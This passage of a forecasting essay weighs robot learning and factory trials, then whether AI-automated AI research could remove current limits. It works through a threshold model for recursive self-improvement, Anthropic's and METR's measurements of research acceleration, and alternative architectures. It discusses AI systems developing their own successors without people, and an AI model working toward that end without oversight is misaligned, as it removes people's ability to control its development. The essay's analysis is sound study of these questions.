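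Robots also need less and less data to learn new tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that by August a model could copy a new task from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with 59% average success over ten tasks. Five minutes of data raised the average to 83%. Demonstrations recorded in a simulator sometimes worked too, even though the model had never trained on simulated data. The tasks were short and simple, such as twisting the lid off a jar. If such learning extends to finer work, a technician might need only minutes to teach a robot to fit a new pump's tubing.

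Physical Intelligence, another start-up, claims similar flexibility. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model matches versions tuned for single tasks, and that it enabled a robot to fold laundry although no training data showed that robot doing so. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes in September. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials of jobs such as making beds, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour.

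The developers ran all of these tests on their own models. In Anthropic's study, a rare outside test of a VLA, MolmoAct failed every new task in familiar scenes. MolmoAct is older and weaker than the companies' best systems, but the result is a good reason to test those systems independently too.

### Robots at work

Factories measure robots by more than whether they finish a task. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that the success rate of a Xiaomi humanoid supplying nuts on a car production line rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, while people achieve about 99%. That is roughly one nine of reliability every six months, much faster than the 20 to 30 months that Karpathy's experience at Tesla suggests. However, it covers just one simple job. If each operation takes 76 seconds, the robot would fail about eight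 times in an eight-hour shift and a person about four. Xiaomi has not disclosed how often staff had to step in. On two newer jobs, sorting flexible panels and folding containers, the robot succeeds 90% of the time.

Speed is a bigger problem. At a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, Kuavo humanoids succeed more than 98% of the time but take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* adds that the robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. They ran for about 1,000 hours in their first year. Even if that figure is for each robot, it is only about half a full-time worker's year. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and that a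 person has to change the robot's hands between some jobs.

Figure's robots also worked at a BMW plant in the United States for 11 months. Their only task was loading sheet-metal parts, and they loaded 90,000 in more than 1,250 hours, about one every 50 seconds (Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*). Carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons with human workers, so these figures show that the robots can work for long periods, but not that they are worth their cost.

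More specialised robots have a longer record. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has sorted over 100 million parcels with machines that combine learned models and conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. They had collected 22 years of data in four years of paid work, and Goldberg thinks collecting data this way is the fastest realistic way to close the gap.

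All of these robots follow steps that an engineer has already specified. Building the first prototype of a pump is harder, because each unit is slightly different and nobody has worked out the steps yet. City News Service reports that humanoid robots are not expected to do highly technical car-making jobs, such as fitting wiring, for at least eight years.

### How much engineering needs a robot

Many engineers seldom build what they design. The pump's engineers write requirements, draw parts, simulate them and send files to a supplier, whose technicians run the machines. An AI could likewise send a bracket to a milling shop, ask a technician to fit the seal and use the measurements to revise the design. It could direct a person by giving one instruction every few seconds, though that rate is far too slow to balance a humanoid robot.

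Existing machines can do much of the rest. Milling machines and 3D printers already work from files, and a laboratory rig can run the pump for weeks while software records its flow rate. CUNY Journalism reports that manufacturers generally prefer machines built for a particular job to humanoids. It describes a company whose software lets standard industrial arms follow instructions in plain English. Another company sells welding machines that adapt to differences between parts. A shipbuilder that uses them said they help with jobs where it needs "10,000 things done just once". Prototype work also involves many one-off tasks.

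Poor robot control is therefore a strong objection to the forecast that AI will soon build physical products without people, but a much weaker one to the forecast that it will match engineers. Depending on a technician is still a drawback, because someone has to be available for every test. The technician may also feel that a seal is binding but be unable to say exactly how, so the technician's report would lack some of the information that Brooks says video lacks.

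## Whether AI research or new architectures could remove the limits soon

Proponents can accept many of these objections without changing their predicted dates. They argue that AI is taking over AI research, so faster research will soon supply whatever today's models lack. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible result that researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that this outcome is not inevitable. Critics such as LeCun expect the solution to come from a new architecture instead, but that might not take decades either.

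### The loop and its threshold

The first reply depends on a loop:

1. A company builds a more capable model.
2. Its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and test ideas, so they get more research done.
3. The research produces better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computing power.
4. The company uses those algorithms to train the next model, and the loop starts again.

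Many industries have loops like this. Chip makers, for example, design chips on computers. The loop sustains itself only if progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the condition for this:

r × e × c > 1

Here r, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given level of ability requires less computing. Between 2019 and 2026, for example, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of about 700. The researchers assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so r is 1.

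The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so c is about 6.5. The last term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. The loop therefore sustains itself if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

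Nobody has measured e well. Cunningham and colleagues use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their baseline, which brought no clear productivity gain in early 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Spreading this fourfold gain over the 16 points gives an e of (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. The researchers think this estimate is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

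A loop below the threshold can still speed things up considerably. With these figures its strength s is 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, so each gain leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, then another 0.56 times as large as that. The total is

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s) ≈ 2.3

If staff and computing for research keep growing at their old rate, algorithms will eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback. But if those inputs stop growing, progress will slow again.

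Even full automation might not push the loop past the threshold. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this may not follow if discoveries become harder to make, as in agriculture and semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to the model, because an improvement speeds up research only after a company has trained, tested and deployed the new system.

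### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes measuring how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, but none was at AL5.

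Anthropic produced these ratings using its own models. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

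By Amdahl's law, if that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Time spent on supervision lowers the gain, but AI also speeds up much of the remaining work.

OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To estimate success rates, the company had an AI classifier judge its researchers' sessions with agents, excluding sessions with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI says agents still need significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

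By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures the work handed to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

Agents have done worse when they had to run a whole project. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* on agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate study of four autonomous research attempts, which found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

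### Whether progress has sped up

AI could do much of the research without making models improve any faster. Anthropic's estimates of its own rate of progress bear directly on this, and they have been rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's estimate in November was 1.9, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports was higher because it included unreleased models. In September, critics could still point out that Anthropic had not shown a sustained doubling, but this argument is now much weaker.

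Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but stresses that this figure is also very uncertain.

The loop could produce about a doubling without sustaining itself, so METR's result doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the loop is still below the threshold either. The Indian Express reports that in October, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled, e would be above 15% per point as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. But METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is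 not the same as the whole company's.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had an interest in seeming to progress fast. However, METR drew its own conclusions, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further than the company, finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

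The bigger problem for the engineering forecast is what the index measures. METR's estimate covers well-specified, easily checked tasks, and METR warns that the estimate may overstate the real improvement. A model could improve twice as fast at coding without improving any faster at finding out what nurses need from an infusion pump.

### Where the loop could stall

METR saw no evidence of an obstacle big enough to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Some bottlenecks have already appeared. Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

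Experiments could be the next bottleneck, because they need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Some new algorithms may also help only in larger models, so a company could not benefit fully from them until it built more data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

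Uneven progress could also turn an acceleration into a short spurt. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, A is 0.5. Making the second process 100 times as efficient raises A only to 0.99, not quite double. AI is likely to make the fastest progress on processes that are easy to test, such as making a model run faster on existing chips, but some of these have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

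Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow abilities, so it could speed up greatly while engineering ability improves much more slowly. They think this is more likely in the near term. But they say the lag could end if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights in use. Such an algorithm would remove the obstacle to learning on the job, perhaps years before the dates Patel expects.

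### What LeCun, Sutskever and others are building

Some researchers would rather look for such an algorithm directly. LeCun's design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including details that do not matter, such as the glint on a tube. A JEPA first compresses each scene into a list of numbers and predicts only the next list. In a simple form, the training penalty is

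L = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

where x is the current scene, y is what follows, E is the network that compresses a scene, and P is the network that makes the prediction. If E gave every scene the same numbers, the penalty would be zero and the system would have learned nothing, so the design needs a safeguard against this.

LeCun wants to use such predictions for planning. An agent would simulate the results of several actions and choose the best before moving, so it would need less real-world trial and error. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects on command without having seen them before. This is encouraging, but the robot models from Generalist and Physical Intelligence can also cope with new tasks. For now, this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks, and LeCun's company,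 AMI Labs, is trying to make it general.

V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. It differs from language models mainly in what it learns to predict, so its success would be stronger evidence against training on text than against the transformer.

Sutskever is less specific. He has called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and argues that AI is now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". His complaint that models generalise far worse than people does not include a design for fixing the problem. Other start-ups are working on reinforcement learning or on world models, which learn how actions change their surroundings. At least one start-up will not reveal what it is doing. World models already generate images and help train self-driving cars, and Google DeepMind is also developing them, so large AI companies could adopt the idea quickly if it works. But none of these approaches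 has yet produced a system that does an engineer's work better than an LLM does.

### How long a new idea might take

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new architecture is no reason to expect a long wait. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If an era has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within another x years is

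P = x / (t + x)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the era. The fraction of the era that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed, the era's full length is t/u. The era ends within x years if t/u is at most t + x, which means u is at least t/(t + x). The probability of that is x/(t + x). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance of an equally important advance within three years.

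The result depends heavily on which advance marks the start of the era. The dates below come from Alexander's own list of landmarks.

| Start of the era | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

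Alexander uses the middle two rows because LeCun thinks the field went wrong with LLMs, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. This is sensible, but we can't use the formula to work out how big an advance engineering needs.

Alexander's estimate also treats every year alike, although AI research has grown enormously. He thinks this makes it too cautious. If research effort doubles every year and the era's age is measured in total effort instead of years, the 25% chance comes after about five months. However, most of the new researchers work on improving LLMs. Alexander expects the leading companies to avoid risky alternatives as long as scaling works, so effort on new architectures may have grown much more slowly.

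The advance would also have to fix the limits that matter for engineering, and companies would have to turn it into a product. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, though Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which companies have already done. If turning a new idea into a product took one year, the chance of having the product within three years would be 2/11, or 18%. If only half of such advances fixed those limits, the chance would fall to 9%.

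Alexander's argument is a good answer to the claim that AGI must be far off because it needs a new architecture. It gives much less support to the forecast that AI will match engineers within a few years, because even his own figures imply a 75% chance that no comparable advance arrives within three years.

### What faster research cannot speed up

Faster AI research could plausibly remove limits in software. A company can test a new way to compress an agent's history, or to train it to check its guesses, on its own computers and get results within days. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have been in fields where checking is relatively fast, and that checking is more complex and expensive in experimental fields.

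Suppose that developing a robot that can fit a pump's seals takes six months of AI research followed by 18 months of recording touch data. Doubling the speed of the research would shorten the project from 24 months to 21, and a tenfold speedup would shorten it to 18.6. An algorithm that needed half as much data would save nine months, so the results of the research could matter more than its speed.

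Engineers can shorten some physical tests without AI. Heat speeds up the ageing of many plastics, and a common rule of thumb is that the rate doubles with every 10°C. A seal kept 30°C above its normal temperature would age eight times as fast, so a year's ageing would take about 46 days. But the rule is approximate, so manufacturers usually confirm the results with real-time tests. They still have to make moulds and wait for parts.

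Rapid progress could even make certification harder. If a manufacturer needs a year to collect enough evidence about a model and a better one comes out every three months, the evidence will always be about an old model. The manufacturer can keep using the old model, but it gives up the latest improvements.

Human engineers face most of these delays too, so waiting a year for a seal trial would not put an AI at a disadvantage if it learned as much from the result as an engineer would. The delays hold back today's models mainly because training them takes so many examples. An architecture that could learn from a few trials would therefore help physical engineering more than a faster way to improve models that still need thousands of examples.
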